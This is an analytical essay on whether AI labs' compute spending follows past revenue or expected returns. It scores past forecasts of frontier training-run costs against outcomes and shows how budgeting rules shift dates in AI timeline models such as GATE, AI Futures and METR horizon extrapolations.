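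By July 2026, Amazon's free cash flow over the previous year was negative, yet it raised its capex forecast for 2026 from about $200 billion to $220 billion. If Amazon had simply been spending its profits, it would have cut back. AWS sales were growing quickly at the time, so Amazon could have been responding to AI revenue, to the higher sales that this revenue led it to expect, or to both.

### Were the expectations just recent growth, projected forward?

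Managers may base their expectations on recent sales. Gennaioli and colleagues found that finance chiefs similarly looked to recent profits when forecasting earnings. When company profits rose by one percentage point of assets, earnings growth over the next year typically slowed by about 12 points, but finance chiefs expected it to slow by only about 3. They were too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. Wall Street analysts made similar mistakes.

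AI companies have publicly used past growth to predict future revenue, as Dario Amodei did when he projected Anthropic's tenfold growth forward to work out how much compute to order. In a boom like this, past revenue and expected revenue are almost the same variable, so a finding that capex followed AI revenue would not show whether companies were spending what they had earned or what they expected to earn.

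Projecting growth forward is not necessarily a mistake, because sales of a new technology can grow quickly for years, even though profits at ordinary companies tend to return to normal. Anthropic ended up with too little compute in 2026, so its forecast had been too low. OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2026 now looks too high.

Self-reinforcing confidence is dangerous because it can reverse. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, list extrapolation as one way prices can rise above what later profits justify. They think the risk differs across the industry, and that real revenue supports large chip and cloud companies more than it does highly valued private labs or speculative data-centre projects. That distinction is useful, but chipmakers' revenue is largely other companies' capex, so it would also fall if the labs didn't attract the customers they expect.

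If growth slowed, realized revenue and expected returns would affect spending differently. Suppose AI revenue triples from $10 billion to $30 billion in one year, then grows by half to $45 billion the next. The table shows what three companies would order in each year, in billions of dollars.

| How the company decides | Order after revenue triples | Order after growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Half of revenue already earned | 15 | 22.5 |
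| Half of the revenue it expects in two years if the latest growth continues | 135 | 51 |
| Half of the $400 billion it expects AI to earn eventually, whatever recent sales are | 200 | 200 |

While revenue is tripling, the company that projects recent growth and the one with a fixed belief look much alike, since both order several times what AI has earned. After the slowdown, the company that projects recent growth cuts its order by more than 60%, even though revenue has risen by half. The company that spends a share of past revenue orders more, and the one with a fixed belief keeps its order the same.

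When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and when Anthropic sought billions from investors in 2023, neither lab had a sales record that could justify such sums. Belief in the technology must have mattered more to investors then than in 2025, when they could see several years of rapid sales growth.

The slowdown in late 2026 offers a first, weak test of what drove the later spending. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and OpenAI's run rate stopped rising for two months. Anthropic's commitments still rose slightly between two versions of its prospectus. But it could not easily cancel most of them, it was still short of compute, and 47% a quarter is still fast growth. Its new orders in 2027 would be better evidence, because its managers will have had time to react to the slowdown.

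## How the forecasting rules compare with what was spent

Ajeya Cotra forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The largest publicly known run cost about half that. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did much worse. Their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and OpenAI trained a model that year for roughly eleven times as much.

These scores use the cost of a single run, because the forecasters were trying to predict that cost. Labs rarely publish it, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price of chip time.

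### Purchase cost and amortized cost

The cost of a training run depends heavily on whether it includes the full purchase price of the hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the amortized cost of the run, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, was $40 million.

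For a run of less than a year, the hardware part is roughly:

amortized cost = value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 comes from an assumption that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. A three-month run therefore uses up about 8% of the cluster's value at the start of training. If the cluster was already a year old, that is about 6% of its purchase price.

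A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by what a cloud company charges for them. Cottier and colleagues found that this gave cost estimates about twice as high on average. They trust it less for individual models, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate a private price.

Amortized or rental cost is the fair comparison for Cotra's forecast, because she multiplied a budget by the amount of computation each dollar buys. Measured by purchase cost, GPT-4's hardware nearly reached $1 billion two years earlier than she forecast. Purchase cost is more useful for working out who can afford to compete.

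### What the largest runs cost

The table gives estimates for the final training run, in millions of dollars.

| Model | Year | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Released 2020 | 2–5 | Range of two published estimates |
| GPT-4 | Released 2023 | 40 | Amortized |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Released 2023 | 30 | Amortized |
| GPT-4.5 | Trained 2024 | about 390 | Rental price |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Released 2025 | 490 | Both methods |

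The lower figure for GPT-3 is an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A tournament team used the higher figure, $4.6 million.

The GPT-4.5 figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range, the run cost about $390 million. The total would be $130 million with all three at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

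Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. At rental prices of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Adding depreciation to the cost of power gives the same total. This agreement suggests the hourly price is about right, but both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes from vague public statements by xAI.

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise put current frontier runs at about $500 million. The report is only weak confirmation because it takes much of its training compute data from Epoch AI.

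Labs may have trained larger models without disclosing them, but the largest known runs still give a useful picture of the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, that trend gives about $310 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and $740 million a year later. Grok 4 cost more than the trend implied for its release date, but by mid-2026 the largest known run was below the trend.

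### How the forecasts scored

The table compares each forecast with the outcome, in millions of dollars. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | For the year | Forecast cost | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend, extended to Carey's ceiling for a company | about 2022 | 20,000 | 40 | 0.002 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2024 | 35 | 390 | 11 |
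| Dario Amodei, in 2024 | 2024 | about 1,000 | 390 | 0.4 |
| Cotra | 2025 | 1,000 | 490 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation | 2025 | 380 | 490 | 1.3 |

Carey gave his dates as upper bounds, so the first row is evidence against the trend but doesn't contradict his forecast. The trend ended long before any company ran out of money to continue it.

Epoch AI's extrapolation of past costs came closest, although its 90% interval was very wide. Cotra's forecast was off by a factor of two, or about 2.5 if it was in 2020 dollars, which is still good for a five-year forecast of something that grew at least a hundredfold. Her short-term forecast was less accurate. She expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, four to ten times the estimates of GPT-3's cost.

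The accuracy of the superforecasters' prediction depends on whether unreleased models count. GPT-4 was still the most expensive publicly announced model in May 2024, and its $40 million cost almost exactly matched their forecast. But the forecast was for the end of 2024, and OpenAI had probably finished the main GPT-4.5 training run by September, though it did not release the model until 2025.

Their growth rate is harder to defend. They expected the cost of the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, it doubled about every eight months, or about every eleven months if GPT-4's cost is calculated at rental rates. Grok 4 cost more than their median forecast of $300 million for 2050.

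Amodei's forecast suggests that inside information does not guarantee accuracy. He ran a lab that was training such models, but his forecast was about as far off as the one Cotra had made four years earlier. It may have been closer than it appears if he was counting more than the final training run, or if Anthropic or another lab trained a billion-dollar model that outsiders do not know about.

Davidson's model is harder to score because he forecast how investment would respond to events. In the default settings of its interactive version, spending on the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year until people notice AI's economic value. Starting from $40 million in 2022, that gives about $270 million in 2025, a little over half of what Grok 4 cost. The estimate could be low because his early growth rate was too low or because investors had already noticed AI's value, and the cost of one run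 is not enough to tell which.

### Did better algorithms matter more than bigger budgets?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) reviewed why Cotra's original median date for transformative AI, in the early 2050s, now looks too late to many forecasters. Drawing on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, he concluded that Cotra and Davidson were "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computation. Their main mistake, he concluded, was underestimating algorithmic progress, the yearly reduction in the compute a developer needs to reach the same performance.

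The costs of training runs support the first part of Cotra's forecast. Her spending forecast for 2025 was fifty times her figure for the end of 2020, which implies growth of about 2.2-fold a year. That is close to the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues measured, but below the 3.5-fold a year since 2020 that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) attributes to later Epoch AI modelling. There has been little time to test the slower rate she forecast for the years after 2025, a doubling every two years.

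Alexander's second claim also holds up. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's estimate is 3.0 times. Over five years, that difference compounds to a 65-fold error, while Cotra's forecast of the 2025 budget was off by a factor of two. Estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain, and the safety report's range is two to six times a year. At two times a year, the five-year error would be about ninefold, still much larger than her error on spending.

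Cotra had said she did very little research on this input. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers cannot optimize directly for a system nobody has built. Alexander points to later work showing that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task.

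He is less accurate about the effect of correcting the inputs. He says that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date of full automation only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate, which is much harder to check, that AI systems in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research.

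### Where OpenAI's compute went

A lab's largest training run is a small part of what it spends on research. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, in billions of dollars, based on documents OpenAI had shown to investors.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about 0.5 |
| Other training and research | about 4.5 |
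| Running models for customers | 1.8 |
| Total | about 6.8 |

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute went to final training runs. The rest paid for smaller experiments, computer-generated training data, basic research and unreleased models.

These figures are rough. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They listed $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and so counted $2 billion of spending in 2024. The table also leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. In the separate leak of OpenAI's accounts, the cost of running its models was about twice the figure here.

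The finding about final runs is better supported, because two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, according to their share-listing documents. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's. They suggest that a company behind the frontier can copy what worked for others and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

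### Tying research compute to last year's revenue

To see how a budget tied to past AI revenue would have done, suppose a modeller had assumed that:

research compute this year = share × last year's revenue

Research compute includes final runs, experiments and other internal work, but not serving customers. The table shows the ratio of actual research compute to the amount the rule would have allowed, for three values of the share. Revenue and compute are in billions of dollars.

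| Lab and year | Last year's revenue | Research compute | Miss at a 100% share | Miss at 50% | Miss at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 1–2 | 5 | 2.5–5 times | 5–10 | 10–20 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.7 | 9 | 2.4 times | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 13.1 | 25–37 | 1.9–2.9 times | 3.8–5.7 | 7.7–11 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 0.39 | 3.8–4.8 | 10–12 times | 19–25 | 39–50 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4.6 | about 19 | 4.1 times | 8.3 | 17 |

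Several entries are estimates:

- OpenAI's 2023 revenue was somewhere between the $1 billion that David Cahn counted and the $2 billion run rate that its finance chief later gave.
- The $9 billion for 2025 is a projection reported by Epoch AI.
- OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The table assumes that half to three-quarters goes to research, as in the two previous years.
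- Anthropic's prospectus gives at least 52% of compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least 66% a year later. The 2025 range applies both shares to the full year's $7.3 billion.
- The 2026 estimate for Anthropic uses the 66% share and assumes that it spends as much on compute in the fourth quarter as in the third.

The rule underestimates spending in every row, even with the share set to 100%, which would put all of a lab's revenue from the previous year into research compute and leave none for salaries or serving customers. Halving the share doubles the factor by which the estimate falls short. A share of about 240% would match OpenAI's spending in 2025, but it would predict only $0.9 billion for Anthropic that year, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent.

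The formula's miss for Anthropic was much smaller in 2026 than in 2025, because the company's research compute grew more than fourfold while the revenue in the formula grew almost twelvefold. OpenAI's miss may not have shrunk at all, because its compute and its previous year's revenue both grew about three- to fourfold, but the 2026 figures are too uncertain to tell.

Most of the forecasting error comes from using last year's revenue. Epoch AI found that once Anthropic reached a $1 billion run rate, its revenue grew tenfold per year. At that rate, last year's revenue is only a tenth of this year's. Research compute was about 69% of same-year revenue at OpenAI in 2025 and is on course to be about 36% at Anthropic in 2026. It clearly exceeded same-year revenue only at OpenAI in 2024, when it was 135%. At Anthropic in 2025, it was between 80% and 105%.

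A rule based on an accurate forecast of the current year's revenue would therefore have worked much better, but neither modellers nor the labs ordering capacity could have known that revenue in advance. Even with an accurate forecast, the share of revenue that matched actual spending would have ranged from about a third to more than 100%. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, nearly eleven times its revenue that year.

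### Applying the rule to a single run

Timeline models often need the cost of the largest training run rather than total research spending, and the revenue-tied rule looks better on that measure. GPT-4.5's training run cost about 20–40% of OpenAI's revenue from the year before, so a cap of half the previous year's revenue would have allowed it.

The same cap would have been far too high for 2025. Half of OpenAI's 2024 revenue was $1.85 billion, but GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had found that it could get more from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and that competition left it no time to scale that stage up further. OpenAI's budget for research compute nearly doubled in 2025, and a $1 billion training run would have used about a ninth of it.

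This also affects Cotra's score, because she forecast what a company would be willing to pay. A run that cost $490 million does not show that no company would have paid $1 billion. The size of the largest run also depends on what researchers think is the best use of the chips.

xAI's Grok 4 would probably have broken the rule by a wide margin. Elon Musk had founded the company only in 2023, and it had sold little by the time it began assembling the chips. The next record may come from a company like that, in which case a rule fitted to OpenAI's accounts would miss it.

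### Why capex can soar while the largest run does not

Five hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capex in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Grok 4's estimated cost was about 0.3% of that. Part of the difference is due to accounting, because capex is a purchase cost and the Grok 4 estimate is amortized.

Most of the computing also goes to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose all three divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2024. Of every $100 spent on AI compute worldwide:

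- $20–30 would go to the three labs;
- $15–22 of that would go to research;
- $1.40–2.10 of the research money would go to final training runs, which the labs would split between several models.

Google and Meta own roughly another third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI guesses that the two companies' own AI labs use about half of that share. Google rents much of its compute to cloud customers, and both companies need a lot for services such as recommending videos and posts.

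Some of the capex has not yet provided any computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the nearly $700 billion expected for the year includes data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity.

For these reasons, capex and the cost of the largest run can grow at very different rates, and either can grow faster. From 2023 to 2025, capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose about 2.5-fold, while the record cost of a single run rose about twelvefold, from GPT-4 to Grok 4. In 2026 those companies were on course to nearly double their capex, but by mid-year no known run had cost more than Grok 4's.

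Capacity that companies paid for in 2026 could still allow much larger training runs later. The safety report cites projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation of models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* gives $1–3 billion for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's estimate. Cotra's path reaches $2 billion in 2027.

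## What expected returns change in timeline models

A rule that tied research compute to last year's revenue would have underestimated OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending by a factor of 2 to 50. In a timeline model, such an error might move the predicted date of transformative AI by several years or by less than two. The shift depends on how fast budgets grow, how fast the required training run gets cheaper, and whether the error keeps growing.

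### Two rules and a $90 billion run

The backward-looking rule sets this year's training budget as a share of last year's revenue:

B(t) = s × R(t − 1)

The forward-looking rule applies the same share to the revenue the company expects next year:

B(t) = s × E[R(t + 1)]

Here B is the training budget, R is AI revenue, s is the share, and E marks an expectation.

A hypothetical company has AI revenue of $100 billion in 2026, and that revenue triples every year. In this example, the company will spend 30% of revenue on its largest training run, and transformative AI requires a $90 billion run, more than 180 times the estimated cost of Grok 4. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars, assuming the company forecasts its revenue correctly.

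| Year | Revenue | Backward-looking budget | Forward-looking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2027 | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2028 | 900 | 90 | 810 |

The company can afford the run in 2026 under the forward-looking rule and in 2028 under the backward-looking one. The forward-looking budget is always nine times the backward-looking one, because revenue triples twice between last year and next year. Both budgets triple every year, so the company can always afford a given run two years earlier under the forward-looking rule. If the run cost $810 billion, the dates would be 2028 under the forward-looking rule and 2030 under the backward-looking one.

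Tripling revenue is realistic for a year or two. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. It also notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The $810 billion budget in the last row assumes revenue of $2.7 trillion in 2029, so the table can't reasonably be extended far.

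The gap is shorter if the required run gets cheaper. Suppose its cost falls threefold a year, roughly the rate at which Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve. The run then costs $30 billion in 2027, and the backward-looking company can afford it that year, only one year late. In general:

delay in years = log(budget error) ÷ log(yearly budget growth × yearly fall in cost)

If budgets triple and the cost falls to a third every year, a fiftyfold error delays the date by only 1.8 years. If budgets double every two years and the cost halves every 2.5 years, the same error delays it by 6.3 years.

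### When the head start grows

If a company sets its budget by the revenue it expects a fixed number of years ahead, the projected date moves earlier once, but the budget's growth rate doesn't change. For the budget to grow faster than revenue, the company has to look further ahead each year or spend a larger share of the revenue it expects.

If the company in the example bases its budget on the revenue it expects one year ahead in 2026, two years ahead in 2027 and three years ahead in 2028, the budget goes from $90 billion to $810 billion to $7.3 trillion. The budget grows ninefold a year while revenue triples. This growth could not last, because by 2028 the company would be spending 30% of the revenue it expected for 2031.

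A one-time change of outlook can look like a lasting increase in the growth rate of investment. A company that used the backward-looking rule in 2025 and the forward-looking rule in 2026 would raise its budget from $3.3 billion to $90 billion, a 27-fold increase, and then go back to tripling it each year. Extrapolating from those two years would give a 2027 budget of $2.4 trillion, but the actual budget would be $270 billion. Davidson's rule, in which investment speeds up once people notice AI's value, also produces a period of faster growth, but it lasts longer in his model.

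Labs do not seem to have been spending further ahead of their revenue by 2026. Anthropic's spending on research compute was 10 to 12 times the previous year's revenue in 2025, and about four times in 2026. Its revenue grew at a similar rate in both years, so the drop is equivalent to planning about five months less far ahead, although Anthropic may instead have spent a smaller share of the revenue it expected. OpenAI's multiple shows no clear change.

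### What the example leaves out

If the company expects $300 billion of revenue in 2027 but gets $150 billion, it has still paid for the $90 billion run in 2026. The date of that run depends on the company's forecast, even though the forecast was wrong. But the error would delay later runs. If revenue then grew by half each year and the company forecast this correctly, its budget would drop to $68 billion in 2027. A $200 billion run that it had expected to afford in 2027 would have to wait until 2030.

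Limits on outside funding can delay a run. The forward-looking company spends $90 billion on one run in 2026, when its revenue is $100 billion. If its other costs take 60% of revenue, it needs $50 billion from investors or another business. If it can raise only $20 billion, it has to wait until 2027, when its own revenue will cover the run. The forward-looking rule then brings the date forward by one year instead of two.

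Both columns of the table assume the same revenue, but a company that trains smaller models may sell less. If the backward-looking company's revenue only doubles each year after 2026, it cannot afford the run until 2029. Because it also grows more slowly, it falls further behind every year.

This dependence can also make the forward-looking rule useless for setting a budget. If every $90 billion of compute reliably brought in $300 billion the next year, a company that expected $300 billion would spend $90 billion and be right, as would one that expected $600 billion and spent $180 billion. The rule would fit any budget, so to choose one, a modeller would need to know how much customers were willing to buy or investors would lend.

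### GATE: a planner who invests for future output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates how much an ideal planner running the world economy would invest in AI. It has no rule tying investment to revenue. The planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides compute between training AI systems and running them.

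The goal is to maximize the total value of consumption over time:

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is impatience, n is population growth, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner gives up consumption today if AI will produce enough extra consumption later.

Training with more compute lets AI do more kinds of work, and running more copies gets more of that work done. This raises output, and the planner reinvests part of it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), GATE's estimate of the compute needed for full automation uses the same method as Cotra's.

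Building quickly costs extra. For ordinary capital, the cost of adding I to an existing stock K is:

cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

If K is $100 billion and *a* is 2 (an illustrative value), adding $50 billion of capital costs $75 billion, and adding $100 billion costs $200 billion. GATE has a similar penalty for adding computing hardware too fast.

In the standard version of Epoch AI's GATE model, the planner knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate each task, so it invests long before AI produces much. *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that investment in computing exceeds 10% of world GDP in the model, about 50 times the actual level when the post was published.

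Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best AI investment for 2025 in the standard version of the model was $25 trillion, about 65 times the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that year. The planner's figure is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation added that much to annual output, achieving it six months sooner would be worth $25 trillion.

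Epoch AI built two optional features that make the planner more cautious:

- **Uncertainty about automation.** In one setting, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The two possibilities look identical until AI passes 30%, when the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible and no longer has this reason to hold back.
- **Undervalued research.** The planner acts as if research spending were less effective than it is, by a factor of ten in Potlogea and Ho's test. This stands in for companies that cannot keep all the benefits of their discoveries.

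With both features on, initial investment falls from 24% of world output to around 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. That is still about 40 times what the four companies spent. The research feature has almost no effect by itself, probably because it doesn't change the return on chips and data centres.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons for the gap, including possible regulation, taxes on high profits, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow each other. They don't know which matters most, but they take the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

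That evidence is weak. GATE assumes that full automation is achievable, even when its planner doubts it, but real investors may reasonably think that it isn't achievable. GATE also has no competing companies, share prices or interest rates. Its planner collects every benefit of AI, so it will invest far more than a cloud company that has to earn a profit on its servers.

In GATE, higher expected payoffs bring investment and automation forward, and doubt delays them. The direction of these effects is more believable than the model's numbers. The standard version predicts economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions.

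### AI Futures: revenue as a measure of capability

The model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takes compute growth as an input. It doesn't simulate investment decisions, so the forecasters have to predict how much compute labs will have. For the original scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) based its forecast of compute production on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain.

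In 2026 the group began using revenue to estimate when AI would reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure how revenue has risen with capability. The leading lab's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.
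2. Guess how much revenue the leading lab would have when it reached the milestone. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested watching for when AI coding revenue was about to pass the combined income of all software engineers.
3. Work out the capability that goes with that revenue, and use the model to estimate when AI will reach it.

A simplified calculation shows how much the date depends on the growth rate and the revenue assigned to the milestone. If annualized revenue is $80 billion and the milestone corresponds to $1 trillion (an invented figure), revenue growing sixfold a year reaches it in about 17 months, and revenue growing tenfold a year reaches it in about 13. Raising the milestone to $2 trillion adds about five months at sixfold growth. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and used a current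 growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

Unlike in a revenue-tied budget, weak sales would not reduce the compute available for training in the group's forecast. They would delay the forecast date only by suggesting that AI is less capable than expected. If investors stopped funding labs, the forecast would not change until someone edited the compute input. One forecaster said the group had not updated its inputs since December, and that he had become more optimistic about capex since then.

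Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability. If Anthropic moved servers from research to customers, its revenue would probably rise and the milestone would look closer, even though its research had slowed. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out how labs divide their compute and their profit margins.

Revenue can keep up with a forecast even when technical progress falls behind it, as happened in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but estimated that AI was progressing at only about 65% of the predicted pace across all its measures.

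The group also estimates the milestone date with two other methods. One uses how much AI speeds up programmers, and the group trusts it most. The other uses the length of coding tasks AI can complete. All three methods give similar dates, which makes the group somewhat more confident. But all three use the same compute forecast, so their agreement is no evidence that labs will be able to pay for that much compute.

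A slowdown in compute does delay the group's dates. At 65% of the original pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, up to about a year later. These dates come from early 2026, before the group added revenue to the model.

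### What slower compute growth would do

Research by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, shows why growth rates matter more than a head start. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a 39-minute horizon at a 50% success rate. Eight doublings, at 218 days each, would bring the horizon to one month of work in about 4.8 years.

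AI would reach the target horizon seven months sooner if o1's horizon had been twice as long, but 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this growth to compute. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute:

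growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

γ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute and algorithms, λ is how much experiments help research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this simplifies to:

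growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Growth here means the rate of increase on a logarithmic scale. Horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues could use past data to estimate the constant that relates the two growth rates, without knowing its components. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

The model takes future spending up to 2030 from OpenAI's own projections, as reported in the press, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. It therefore relies on OpenAI's managers to foresee what the company will be able to afford. The managers forecast revenue very optimistically but still planned for compute to grow more slowly from about 2028. A company can expect enormous returns and still be unable to keep increasing its spending at the same rate.

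In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is longer, at seven years, because AI has further to go when the slowdown starts. The delays would be shorter if horizons grew faster before 2028 than they did up to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation after allowing for differences between model families and tests, and 95% after they corrected for inefficient training. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

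Their biggest assumption is that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a future in which automated researchers rapidly improve AI without more compute. The AI Futures Project's model allows AI to speed up AI research, which may be one reason a slowdown delays its milestone by about one year instead of four to seven. The two groups also forecast different milestones and assume different slowdowns, so the comparison is rough.

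Compute growth can slow even if spending plans do not. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer because developers have to move from renting chips to buying them, and then to building data centres and expanding chip factories. If a lab triples its order every year but each order takes six months longer to arrive than the last, its new capacity arrives every 18 months and grows only about 2.1-fold a year. To keep capacity tripling every year, the lab would have to increase its orders 5.2-fold a year, so it would need to plan further and further ahead.

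There may also be too few chips to buy. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of shortages of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In that case, some of the extra spending prompted by higher expected returns would raise chip prices instead of buying more chips. A model that converts larger budgets into compute at a fixed price would then give a date that is too early.

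### When a simpler rule is good enough

Many forecasters do not model investment decisions. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* projects investment separately from algorithms and hardware. In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues still assumed a fixed yearly growth rate for frontier spending. Epoch AI updated its data for *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* and found that the earlier compute trend had held.

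Extrapolating past costs gave the most accurate forecast of the largest training run of 2025. It also avoids the circularity in Cotra's forecast, which assumed that companies would see transformative AI as a realistic prize.

For the next one or two years, extrapolating a trend is a reasonable default because developers have already ordered much of the capacity they will use, though known orders are a better guide when available. Up to about 2030, extrapolation is defensible with a wide range of error, since a developer could stop scaling or suddenly start a much larger run.

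A forecast that extends the trend in training costs needs to explain who will pay. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will reach $90 billion in mid-2031 and pass 1% of current American GDP in late 2032. The data from 2016 to 2025 don't show that developers can or will spend that much.

A revenue limit is more useful over five to ten years than over a single year. Investors can cover a lab's losses for several years, but they will not fund ever-larger losses indefinitely. Revenue therefore has to cover most of the lab's costs over the whole period, including training, even if it covers less than half of them in a particular year. A modeller should cap total spending over the period at revenue plus any outside funding and profits from other businesses.

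A modeller could make the backward-looking rule fit each year by raising the share. In the example, 270% of last year's revenue gives the same budget as 30% of next year's, as long as revenue keeps tripling. But if revenue reaches $300 billion in 2027 and then grows by only 50% a year, the 270% rule gives a budget of $810 billion for 2028, almost twice that year's revenue. A company that anticipated the slowdown would budget 30% of 2029 revenue, or about $200 billion.
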